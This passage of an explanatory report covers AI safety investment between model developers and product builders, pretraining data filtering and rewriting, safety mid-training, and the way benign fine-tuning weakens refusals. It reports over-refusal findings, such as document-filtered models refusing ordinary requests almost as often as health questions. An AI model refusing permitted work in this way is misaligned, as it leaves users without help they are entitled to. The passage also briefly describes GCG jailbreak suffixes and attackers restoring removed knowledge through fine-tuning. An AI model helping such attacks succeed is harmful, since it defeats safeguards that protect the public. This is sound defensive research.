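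In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the effect to food inspection. If the law makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers, the suppliers may relax their own checks.

### Why a promise is not enough

Safety floors for both sides can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the product must reach 1.0, each side invests 0.5. Each then earns 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5² = 0.25, compared with 0.1875 without a rule, and the product is twice as safe. No other pair of investments gives the two sides a higher combined payoff.

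They might try to reach the same result by promising each other to invest 0.5. The developer has to invest first. The builder can then keep its promise and earn 0.25, or invest only 0.25 and earn 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.25² = 0.3125, so it earns more by breaking the promise. That would leave the developer with 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5² = 0.125, which is less than it earns with no agreement. The developer expects this, so it does not invest 0.5.

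Each side pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue from it. Regulation can solve this problem by acting as a commitment device, which makes it too costly for a party to go back on its word. The developer can invest more because the builder cannot legally stop at 0.75.

The table gives the results for several rules, all calculated from the two payoff formulas with an equal split.

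| Floor | Developer reaches | Product reaches | Developer earns | Builder earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1.0 for the product | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the product | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict floor on the product alone makes it as safe as floors on both the product and the developer. But the developer invests only enough to keep the builder from withdrawing, and the builder makes no profit. A real builder would probably not stay in business on those terms. A floor on the developer alone also raises safety, at the developer's expense.

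A contract, like a law, could serve as a commitment device. The journal version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026), points out that the two sides do badly without regulation partly because their contract only divides revenue. A contract that also sets a minimum investment for each side could have the same effect as the two floors, but each side would have to be able to check the other's work and claim a penalty if that work falls short.

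### Competing builders and negotiated fees

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about weak rules. Its model has one provider and at least two builders that compete for customers. The provider first invests in safety, then negotiates a fee with each builder separately. The builders then decide how much safety work to add and, finally, how much to produce.

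Accidents cost the builders money, through fines or a damaged reputation, but cost the provider nothing directly. Tsoy gives the example of a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider still has a reason to prevent such errors, because builders will pay more for a safer model.

Tsoy measures safety work in training examples. A builder's cost for each unit it produces is

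*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

where *k* is the number of safety examples that the builder collects and *n* is the provider's number. The constant *a* covers costs that more examples cannot reduce, *b* sets how much accidents cost, and β sets how quickly examples reduce them. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general examples are less useful to a builder than examples from its own field. If ρ is 0.5, for instance, 2,500 of the provider's examples are worth 50 of the builder's own.

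Each further example prevents fewer accidents than the one before, but costs the same to collect. A builder therefore stops when the next example would cost more than it saves. That point depends only on the combined total of the provider's and builder's work, so the builder adds whatever is needed to reach a fixed target. If the target is 100 examples and the provider's work is worth 50, the builder adds 50, but if the provider's work is worth only 25, the builder adds 75.

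#### Why the provider may invest too little

Suppose ten builders each have a target of 100 and ρ is 0.5. An example costs the provider $1 and a builder $10, perhaps because the builder has to pay doctors to write it. The cheapest way for the industry to reach the target is for the provider to collect 2,500 examples and each builder to add 50, at a total cost of about $7,500.

Suppose also that the provider charges flat subscription fees and has enough bargaining power to capture half of what its work saves the builders. It will then collect only 625 examples, because going from 625 to 2,500 would cost it $1,875 but raise its fees by only $1,250, half of the $2,500 the builders would save. Each builder then adds 75 examples instead of 50, and the total cost is about $8,125. The underinvestment wastes money without making the products any less safe.

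The builders could afford to pay the provider for the extra work. But each negotiates separately, and the work benefits all of them, so no single negotiation results in the payment.

The type of fee also matters. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more under subscriptions than under per-token fees. A per-token fee makes each additional use more expensive, so builders use the model less and the provider gains less from improving it.

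#### Why builders may invest more than suits the industry

A notes company whose assistant invents fewer diagnoses has lower costs and can win hospital contracts from its rivals. The company gains from each contract it wins, but the industry gains much less because a rival has lost the same contract. Competition therefore pushes builders to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

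If five builders' products are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and accidents fall in inverse proportion to the number of examples, Tsoy's formulas put the builders' target about 53% above the level that would maximise industry profit.

The builders are not necessarily doing more than is best for society. In the same example, their target is about 3% below the level that would maximise market welfare, which also counts what customers gain from the products. Market welfare still leaves out direct harm to customers, such as harm to a patient who receives the wrong treatment.

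More competition does not always make products safer, either. Each additional builder leaves less profit for the others, so they aim for a lower level of safety. But the provider's work becomes more valuable when it serves more builders. Tsoy finds that with enough builders, the provider may do so much that the builders add nothing of their own, and from then on safety rises with the number of builders.

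#### What rules do in this model

A floor on the product has no effect if it is below the builders' target, since they would exceed it anyway. A higher floor makes builders invest more and never makes the provider invest less. If the floor is too high, builders may stop using the model because it no longer saves them money.

A legal minimum for the provider can fail to make the product safer. If the law required 2,500 examples from the provider in the case above, each builder would cut its own work from 75 to 50, and safety would stay the same. The industry as a whole would save $625, though the provider would be worse off.

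Tsoy finds that if a regulator splits the existing liability between the provider and the builders, investment in safety stays the same and the provider recovers its share through higher fees. By that reasoning, an indemnity clause mostly affects the price. Tsoy assumes that the two sides negotiate the fee and the builder's safety work together, so the result may not hold for a small builder that has to accept standard terms.

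### Why the models disagree about weak rules

Tsoy says the disagreement arises because the model by Laufer and colleagues uses quadratic costs and does not directly represent bargaining and competition between builders. The shape of the costs seems to matter most, since it determines how a builder responds when the developer does less, before any rule exists.

| Assumption | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
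|---|---|---|
| Cost of a builder's safety work | Rises faster the more it adds | The same for each example |
| Benefit of more safety | The same for each unit | Smaller for each further example |
| Builder's response without a rule | Adds a fixed amount | Tops up to a fixed total |
| Payment to the upstream developer | A share of revenue, settled before it invests | A fee, negotiated after it invests |
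| Competition between builders | None | Yes |
| Effect of a floor below the existing level | Can reduce safety | None |

In the game with quadratic costs, an unregulated builder does not make up for a developer's cuts to safety. This deters the developer from cutting, because the product would be less safe and earn less. A floor removes this deterrent by forcing the builder to fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, builders fill the gap even without a rule, so the provider can already free-ride and a weak floor gives it no new opportunity to do so.

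Competition affects how high a total the builders aim for, but a single builder with the same costs would also add enough to reach a fixed total. Competition therefore can't be the main reason that weak rules are harmless in Tsoy's model.

The timing of payment probably matters too. With a floor of 0.49, the developer in the first model keeps half of the revenue even after contributing nothing. A builder that could negotiate after seeing the developer's work would ask for better terms. Builders in Tsoy's model can do this, so a provider that cuts back receives lower fees.

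Which model is more realistic depends on the risk. Invented diagnoses fit Tsoy's assumptions fairly well, since a notes company can collect more corrected notes at a steady price and each batch will probably fix fewer errors than the last. But if the company has only two doctors to review examples, its costs may rise steeply once they are busy, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

Neither model is a good guide to weapons-related requests. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. In the other model, firms invest in safety because it brings in revenue, and hospitals are unlikely to pay extra for a notes assistant that refuses to discuss nerve agents. If revenue from this kind of safety is close to zero, firms will do almost nothing unless a rule requires it. Any useful floor would then be above the existing level of safety and could not backfire, although it might drive firms out of the market.

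Both models also assume that a builder can only add to the safety of the model it receives, but in practice fine-tuning can undo some of the developer's work. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for later research.

### What builders can use, and how to test the theory

Neither model has been fitted to data from real firms. Laufer and colleagues describe their examples as illustrations, "not calibrated measurements of contemporary regulation", and call for evidence about what rules do in practice. Practitioners should not use either model to predict how much a particular provider will spend, but both are useful for deciding what to ask and measure.

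The notes company can measure the provider's contribution separately from its own. Whenever the provider releases a new version, the company can run it on the same set of recordings, first without its safeguards and then with them. If the bare model's error rate gets worse while the finished product's stays the same, the company is doing work that the provider used to do, and has good reason to ask for a lower price or a fix. Testing only the finished product would not reveal the change.

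A builder can add safeguards without worrying that the provider will relax its own, because a provider with thousands of customers will not change its training when one of them adds a review screen. The models apply when a rule or a common practice changes the behaviour of most builders at once. Regulators and large buyers therefore have more reason than a single builder to worry about the effect, and to set requirements for both sides.

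Data from model updates could show which account of builders is more accurate, even without a new law. When a provider releases a safer version, Laufer and colleagues' account implies that builders will keep adding the same amount of safety, so their products will become safer by the full gain. Tsoy's implies that builders will cut back until their products are only as safe as before. Researchers would need error rates for the bare model and the finished products, and the number of hours or examples builders used for safety work, from before and after the update. They would also need a comparison group of builders that stayed on the old version, since updates often change a model's abilities and price too.

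The claim about weak rules is harder to test because it would take a requirement that applies only to builders and is slightly below what their products already achieve. If the requirement backfires, providers would do less and products would cluster just above the minimum. If Tsoy is right, neither would change. Researchers would need several years of test results for the providers' models with optional filters switched off, along with the fees builders paid.

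A law that places duties on only one side may be hard to find. The EU, for example, places duties on both model developers and product builders. A purchasing standard might be a better case to study. If most hospitals in a country set the same maximum error rate for notes assistants, researchers could study a developer that sells a specialised medical model mainly to the companies that make those assistants. Unlike the provider of a general-purpose model, that developer would depend on those sales enough to respond to the standard.

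## Adding safeguards while the model is being trained

An upstream developer can make a model safer during training in four main ways. It can remove harmful text from the training data, rewrite that text with more context, add examples of refusal, or wait until post-training to teach safe behaviour.

Developers often combine methods. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details from the pretraining text. The developer then trained one copy of the pretrained model for ability and another for safety, and taught a final model to imitate both.

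### Removing harmful text

A training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little compute per document. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for removing biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers used a language model to collect 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject. The filter kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of the documents. A small classifier then checked the rest, and the filter removed those it classified as hazardous. Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

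The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 43% to 35%. When the model had to rate each answer separately, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, about the same as guessing. The filtered models also withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that filtering removed, over ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards could withstand.

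The strict filter reduced the score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, from 44.9% to 43.2%. When the classifier reviewed flagged documents in the last phase of pretraining, the score was 44.8%. However, a broad exam can hide a large loss in one specialty. A published sample of the listed terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies" and elvitegravir, an HIV drug. The strict filter would remove an ordinary article on vaccinating transplant patients that used the first two phrases. In a test set that included general web pages, only 44% of the documents the list flagged were about hazardous biology.

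A thorough filter tends to remove material from neighbouring subjects too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an attempt to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while the strong one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles because they were likely to contain some biology. A narrower target does less damage. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) explains that the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out only the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants).

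In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their results show what someone building a medical product might get from a model whose filter was far too broad. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on two medical exams. One answered a health question by stating that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Scores in biology fell slightly, and those in other subjects did not noticeably change.

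Rathi and Radford also compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. At the same loss of medical ability, removing only the words and phrases did less damage to the model's ability in biology. It also removed medical ability much more thoroughly. To match the largest word-filtered model's prediction error on medical text, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the training compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

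### Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals

Filtering also discards any useful facts in the removed text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep them. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5. If a passage scored 1 to 3, they used a language model to rewrite it in a careful, educational style. They turned passages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. They also used those conversations to produce articles about ethics, which they called moral education. Finally, they inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text so the model would learn to associate the tag with harm.

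Rewriting can still lose facts. In one example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a parent and a child. The published excerpt explains that lynching was connected to racism, but it leaves out the year, the town and the number of victims. A medical text could lose a drug's dose in the same way.

Rewriting text also takes more compute than filtering it. Maini and colleagues generated about 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so this used about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, around a quarter of the compute needed to train their own 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. The compute used for rewriting depends on how much text needs it, so it would be a much smaller share for a larger model trained on the same data.

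A cheaper option is to mark hazardous text and leave it in the training data. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes placing a special token before each hazardous sentence. The aim is for the model to keep the knowledge while learning which parts are dangerous.

Maini and colleagues added the steps one at a time to see which ones mattered. They gave every model the same post-training, then fine-tuned each one on school maths problems and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

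| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusal conversations also added | 25.1% |
| With moral education also added | 20.0% |

Warning tags lowered the rate further, to about 8%. Surprisingly, training only on the safest text made the model more likely to comply than training on unchanged web text. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that the model had never seen harmful material, so it had not learned how to respond to it. They added the steps in a fixed order, so the table does not show how well moral education would work alone.

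Safety pretraining seems to have little effect on how the model handles harmless requests. The researchers tried 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, and the safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the standard one, although they mention a modest increase in over-refusal in their introduction.

### Leaving safety to post-training

A pretrained model continues text, so it may answer a dangerous question because an answer is a likely continuation. Ordinary post-training changes this in steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good responses, including refusals. People or another model then compare the model's answers in pairs and choose the better one in each pair.

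In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses these choices to train a separate reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty for moving too far from the language model's starting point helps to limit the alignment tax. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and uses the choices to make the language model more likely to produce preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

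Maini and colleagues used a common recipe for supervised fine-tuning, combining general conversations with collections of harmful requests and safe responses. Refusals made up about 10% of the data. Immediately after this training, all their models answered almost no harmful requests, including the model pretrained on unchanged web text. The large differences in the table appeared only after the maths fine-tuning. If nobody is going to fine-tune a model further, these tests give a developer little reason to use the more expensive pretraining methods.

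Post-training is also easier to correct. A developer whose model refuses too often can repeat this stage with better examples, but changing a pretraining filter means training the model again from scratch. However, post-training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that training focused on refusals can also interfere with reasoning and with following instructions.

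Zhao and colleagues put safety training in a separate stage between pretraining and post-training. For each of about 185,000 harmful and harmless requests, the model wrote a structured note on the goal, the relevant knowledge and the possible consequences, followed by a reasoned answer. A second model rejected poor examples, and the researchers trained the original model on the rest. In the largest model (8 billion parameters), the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 25.4% to 4.9%, while the average score on general tests rose from 70.3% to 77.1%. The smallest model's general score nearly doubled, from 29.8% to 58.6%. Part of that gain probably came from practice in answering questions, since the baseline model had received no post-training.

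Most of the safety gain survived later training that included only general tasks. But *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites some work in which the effects of this stage lasted and other work in which they tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason. Developers can also add similar material during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text about aligned AI had only a marginal effect on general ability, and recommends doing so alongside post-training.

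### When to start during pretraining

Maini and colleagues used their rewritten text and refusals from the beginning of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether starting later would work better.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using the same kinds of safety material. One model received the material from the start. Two others began with safe text only and received it later, one after 20% of the tokens and the other after 60%. A fourth trained only on safe text. The researchers ran the experiment with and without warning tags. They tested the models after pretraining, after a standard round of post-training, and again after fine-tuning on maths problems.

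The best starting point depended on how the models generated their answers. Ordinary sampling, as used in this experiment, picks each token at random from the ten most likely candidates. The alternative, SafeBeam, develops ten draft answers in parallel. At each step, it estimates how likely each possible continuation is to produce the warning tag next, discards the riskier half, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

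With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% produced the safest models before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe. After the maths fine-tuning, starting at about 20% gave the best results. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was best at all three stages.

SafeBeam relies on the warning tag, so it works well only if the model has learned a reliable link between the tag and harmful text. Introducing the tags early in training gives the model more practice with that link. In support of this, Sam and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell safe from harmful text using the model's internal activity, and it separated the two most cleanly when the tags had been present from the start of training.

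Ordinary sampling does not use the tag, so safety depends on the model itself favouring a safe answer. Sam and colleagues suggest that safety training may work better once the model has a basic grasp of language and facts, and that very early training may teach only shallow rules. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

Deliberate attacks complicate the advice for SafeBeam. The attacks used GCG, an automated method that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. With SafeBeam, models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than the model that started at 0%. With ordinary sampling, timing made no noticeable difference.

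Early safeguards did not reduce general ability. The table gives the average over seven standard tests and the score on one of them, TriviaQA, which measures recall of facts.

| Safeguards start after | Average score | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% |

TriviaQA accounts for more than four-fifths of the difference between the model that started at 0% and the one that saw only safe text. This fits the idea that rewritten text preserves facts that filtering removes. The other tests are less informative. For example, all four models scored close to 20% on CommonsenseQA, the score expected from guessing among five options.

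The researchers also measured over-refusal using everyday, harmless requests. Under ordinary sampling, models whose safeguards started at 0% or 20% complied slightly more often than the others. With SafeBeam, starting the safeguards earlier led to somewhat more refusals, but a larger share of the remaining answers was helpful.

Models that started earlier were also trained on more safety material in total, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues note that more material did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing matters too. That argument does not cover the ability scores, which may be higher for models that started earlier only because they were trained on more rewritten text.

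A provider that runs its own model can choose SafeBeam and train for it. But a developer that publishes its weights cannot make anyone use SafeBeam, and many builders would not want to pay to generate ten drafts for every answer. The results from ordinary sampling are therefore more relevant for open models, and they favour starting at about 20%.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested similar starting points with a different safeguard. They filtered out medical documents and used some of them at regular intervals to train the model to predict medical text less well. Unlike Sam and colleagues, they used the same number of safety steps for every starting point.

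They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring the model's prediction error down to that of an unfiltered model. At 521 million parameters, suppression from the start of training required 13.5 times as much text as filtering alone, and starting 60% of the way through required 16 times as much. However, the later start did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology at every model size, so someone building a medical product would be better off with the earlier start.

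### Why studies disagree about harmful text

O'Brien and colleagues made a model safer by removing text from its training data, but Maini and colleagues found that removal alone made a model less safe. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues deliberately added harmful text.

Li and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's data. The pretrained model with 10% 4chan data scored 50 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 41 for the model trained only on the cleaned text.

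The order reversed when the researchers tried to reduce toxicity. They used steering, which finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the model away from it as it writes. Weak steering lowered toxicity to 16 in the 10% model but only to 36 in the clean model. Strong steering lowered the clean model's toxicity to 20 but did more damage to its general ability to predict text. Direct preference optimisation also worked better on the 10% model, which reached 27 compared with 39 for the clean one. The 10% model's advantage was much smaller with supervised fine-tuning. With steering, toxicity rose again when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the data.

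Li and colleagues explain that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress toxicity with less effect on everything else.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Maini and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.7 billion | 1 billion |
| Change to the text | Removed hazardous biology | Kept only the safest text, then added safety material | Added forum posts |
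| What they measured | Knowledge of the subject | Compliance with harmful requests | Toxicity of the output |
| Effect of removing harmful text | Less knowledge, hard to restore | More compliance | Toxicity harder to suppress later |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because some harms depend on knowledge and others on propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way. Making a pathogen requires precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so removing those documents works. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge. A model can pick up such behaviour from many kinds of text, and it may need to see examples to recognise what to avoid.

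This explanation fits the results, but it remains a hypothesis because the experiments used different models, data and tests. The choice of test also matters because a filtered model might agree to help with a pathogen and then write nonsense. The filtering could then count as a failure on a test of compliance but would count as a success on a test of knowledge.

Filtering a subject out of the training data does not necessarily stop a developer from teaching the model to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. When the filter had removed only medical words and phrases, the models refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. When the filter had removed whole documents, the models refused ordinary requests almost as often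 as health questions, which would be severe over-refusal in a builder's product.

### What a builder can restore

A builder can replace some missing facts by putting documents in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The notes company could likewise supply a drug reference or a hospital's treatment guidelines with each transcript.

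This works only if the software finds the right document. Suppose a doctor mentions elvitegravir and the speech software garbles the name. A model that wasn't trained on the word may replace it with the name of a more familiar drug, and a search for that drug will return the wrong page.

Documents also can't make up for a whole missing field. When Rathi and Radford's filtered models received prompts containing medical terms, they almost always failed to use the terms correctly. Those models were small and lacked medical knowledge altogether, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed a narrower subject and left most general biology in place. The notes company can therefore probably work around a missing fact about a virus, but not a general weakness in biology, in which case it would do better to choose another model.

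Fine-tuning might restore more, if the provider allows it. But a filter that makes it harder for an attacker to restore knowledge by fine-tuning also makes it harder for a hospital. Estimates of how much fine-tuning is needed vary widely. In the experiment by Glarou and Jaggi, a filtered model with 1 billion parameters matched the unfiltered model's prediction error after only 100,000 tokens of medical text, and a model with both filtering and suppression did so after 2.1 million. The models that O'Brien and colleagues tested on exam questions withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Differences in model size and subject may explain part of the gap. A model can also probably reduce its prediction error by learning the vocabulary and style of medical writing, well before it learns the facts.

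Some developers might add a safeguard that also stops the model from using documents it is given. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of a chosen subject. The resulting models resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. This makes misuse harder, though an attacker who could both fine-tune the model and supply documents still succeeded. It also prevents builders from filling gaps in the model's knowledge by supplying documents, which is their simplest repair. Someone building a medical product should therefore ask whether the developer has used such a method, and on which subjects.

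For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues propose a compromise in which every user gets a model trained on filtered data, and trusted users also get access to a separate database of the missing knowledge. An infectious-disease clinic, for example, could then look up what it needs without the provider having to train a second model.

### What belongs at this stage

A developer should remove a subject from pretraining only if the harm depends on specific knowledge, most of that knowledge is in a small and recognisable set of documents, and few legitimate products need it. Methods for producing a biological weapon meet these conditions, but infectious disease as a whole does not. The case for removal is stronger if the developer will publish the weights.

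If the concern is the model's behaviour, the evidence favours keeping some of the difficult text, rewritten or marked, and adding refusals. This is most worthwhile when the developer expects others to fine-tune the model. Behaviour that the developer will want to adjust after seeing the model in use belongs in post-training, and rules that differ between products, such as whether to state lethal drug doses, in the products themselves.

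For the notes assistant, this means the upstream developer should remove personal details from the training text and filter it narrowly for weapons methods. The developer can use post-training to reduce invented details and discourage emotional reliance.

These recommendations rest on experiments with small models, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues used fewer than 26 billion tokens of training text. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model reached 50% on the hazardous-biology test, so a more capable model would have more knowledge to remove. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models got larger, but they only tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. A much larger model might work out missing facts from related text that the filter left in.

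The timing result is even less certain at scale, because Sam and colleagues tested only one model size, and Glarou and Jaggi found that the disadvantage of an early start changed as their models grew. A developer planning a large training run should therefore repeat the timing comparison at several smaller sizes and check whether the best starting point changes. The comparison should also include specialist tests, such as questions from an infectious-disease exam, because the general scores in these experiments would not show the losses that matter most to a builder of medical products.

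## Keeping safeguards in place through fine-tuning

Even well-meant fine-tuning can undo some of the upstream developer's safety work. The notes company could train a model only on good clinical notes and still end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could compromise a model's safety even when nobody intended it. Later studies measured how often this happens and what changes inside the model.

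### Why harmless training data can weaken refusals

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five sets of harmless examples. Of the 138 fine-tuned models, 84 answered at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful test requests than before, which was the researchers' threshold for counting refusals as weakened.

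Most runs used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The table covers the LoRA runs for seven of the models, with three runs per model on each set of examples.

| Training examples | Runs that weakened refusals |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 |
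| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 |

All three GSM8K failures involved OLMo-2-13B. After training on the maths problems, the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 23 to 35 percentage points. Training all of a model's weights did more damage than LoRA. All 18 full-weight runs, which covered two models and the three sets of instructions, weakened refusals.

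Chance also affects how safe a fine-tuned model is. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Models whose training runs differed only in the seed typically differed by 5 points in how many harmful requests they answered, and by as much as 26. One successful test is therefore weak evidence that the next run will be safe, even with the same data.

Clinical notes don't belong clearly to either group. The company's examples all involve one task, like MedQA, but the answers are long free text, like those in the instruction sets. Results for MedQA itself also differ between studies. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), 33% to 38% of harmful requests succeeded, depending on the test, after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on MedQA with LoRA. When Cao and colleagues trained the same model on MedQA or GSM8K, it answered at most 1.4% of harmful requests. The studies used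 different collections of harmful requests, and differences in training may also have contributed to the gap. A builder can't assume that a dataset is safe just because someone else used it without trouble.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart, but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. The paper recommends making safety tests a mandatory part of developing medical models.

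#### What changes inside the model

One possible explanation is that a fine-tuned model forgets which requests are harmful. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, the simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. To measure the separation, they used

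*d′* = (average score for harmful requests − average score for harmless requests) / *s*,

where *s* is the typical spread of scores within each group.

Every fine-tuned model still distinguished harmful from harmless requests at the last token of the request, where *d′* was between 97% and 113% of its original value. This was true even of a model that answered 92% of the harmful requests. The distinction weakened at the last token before the answer begins. There, *d′* had typically fallen to 38% of its original value in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the other models. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and the ones that a model went on to answer had moved furthest.

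A plausible reason is that ordinary training data contains no refusals, so every example teaches the model to start answering straight away, but the study does not establish this. A probe detects information present in a model, which the model may not use. The probes were also less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources. On those requests, models with weakened refusals typically kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer.

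A provider that sells fine-tuning can still use this finding. A monitor that reads the end of the request can keep working after a customer fine-tunes the model. A probe applied just before the answer can rank several fine-tuned versions by how much their refusals have weakened, without generating any answers. But the probe can't replace testing the models' behaviour, because the same reading corresponds to different refusal rates in different models.

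Stopping training early may not help much. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, half of the separation before the answer was typically lost after 25 of the 200 training steps.

### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Hopkins and colleagues found that upstream safeguards can matter even after a builder's training has undone them. Their example is fairness, meaning that a model's output should not depend on a sensitive attribute such as sex.

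Suppose an upstream developer trains a model so that its output barely depends on a patient's sex. A builder then fine-tunes the model to predict heart attacks, and wants its output not to depend on income. The builder may also want to undo the developer's constraint, because heart attack symptoms can differ between men and women.

In the theorem, the upstream model calculates a fixed set of features from each input and adds them up using weights **w**. Fine-tuning keeps the features and replaces the weights with **r**. Three quantities describe how strongly the outputs depend on the attributes:

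- ε_p is the upstream model's dependence on attribute 1.
- ε_v is the fine-tuned model's dependence on attribute 1.
- η_v is the fine-tuned model's dependence on attribute 2.

Hopkins and colleagues proved that

(ε_v / ε_p) × C₅ ≤ ‖**r**‖ ≤ η_v × C₆,

where ‖**r**‖ is the overall size of the new weights, and C₅ and C₆ depend on the features, the weights and the types of constraint. To undo the upstream constraint, the builder has to raise ε_v, which requires larger weights. But keeping η_v low puts a ceiling on the size of the weights. Taken together, the two inequalities give

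ε_v ≤ ε_p × η_v × C₆ / C₅.

For illustration, let C₆/C₅ be 100, ε_p be 0.01 and η_v be 0.05. The builder can then raise ε_v to 0.05, so its model can depend on sex five times as much as the upstream model did. If the upstream developer had used a stricter constraint, with ε_p at 0.002, the limit on ε_v would be 0.01. To get back to 0.05, the builder would have to let η_v rise to 0.25 and accept a much stronger dependence on income. (In practice the constants would change too, so the formula is better for seeing the direction of the effect than its size.)

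#### The Waterbirds experiment

Hopkins and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds in front of land or water. The models had to identify the type of bird, and the background was the sensitive attribute. Water birds appeared mostly in front of water, so a model could gain accuracy by using the background, which would make it unfair in this sense.

The researchers trained upstream image classifiers to minimise

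prediction error + α × unfairness,

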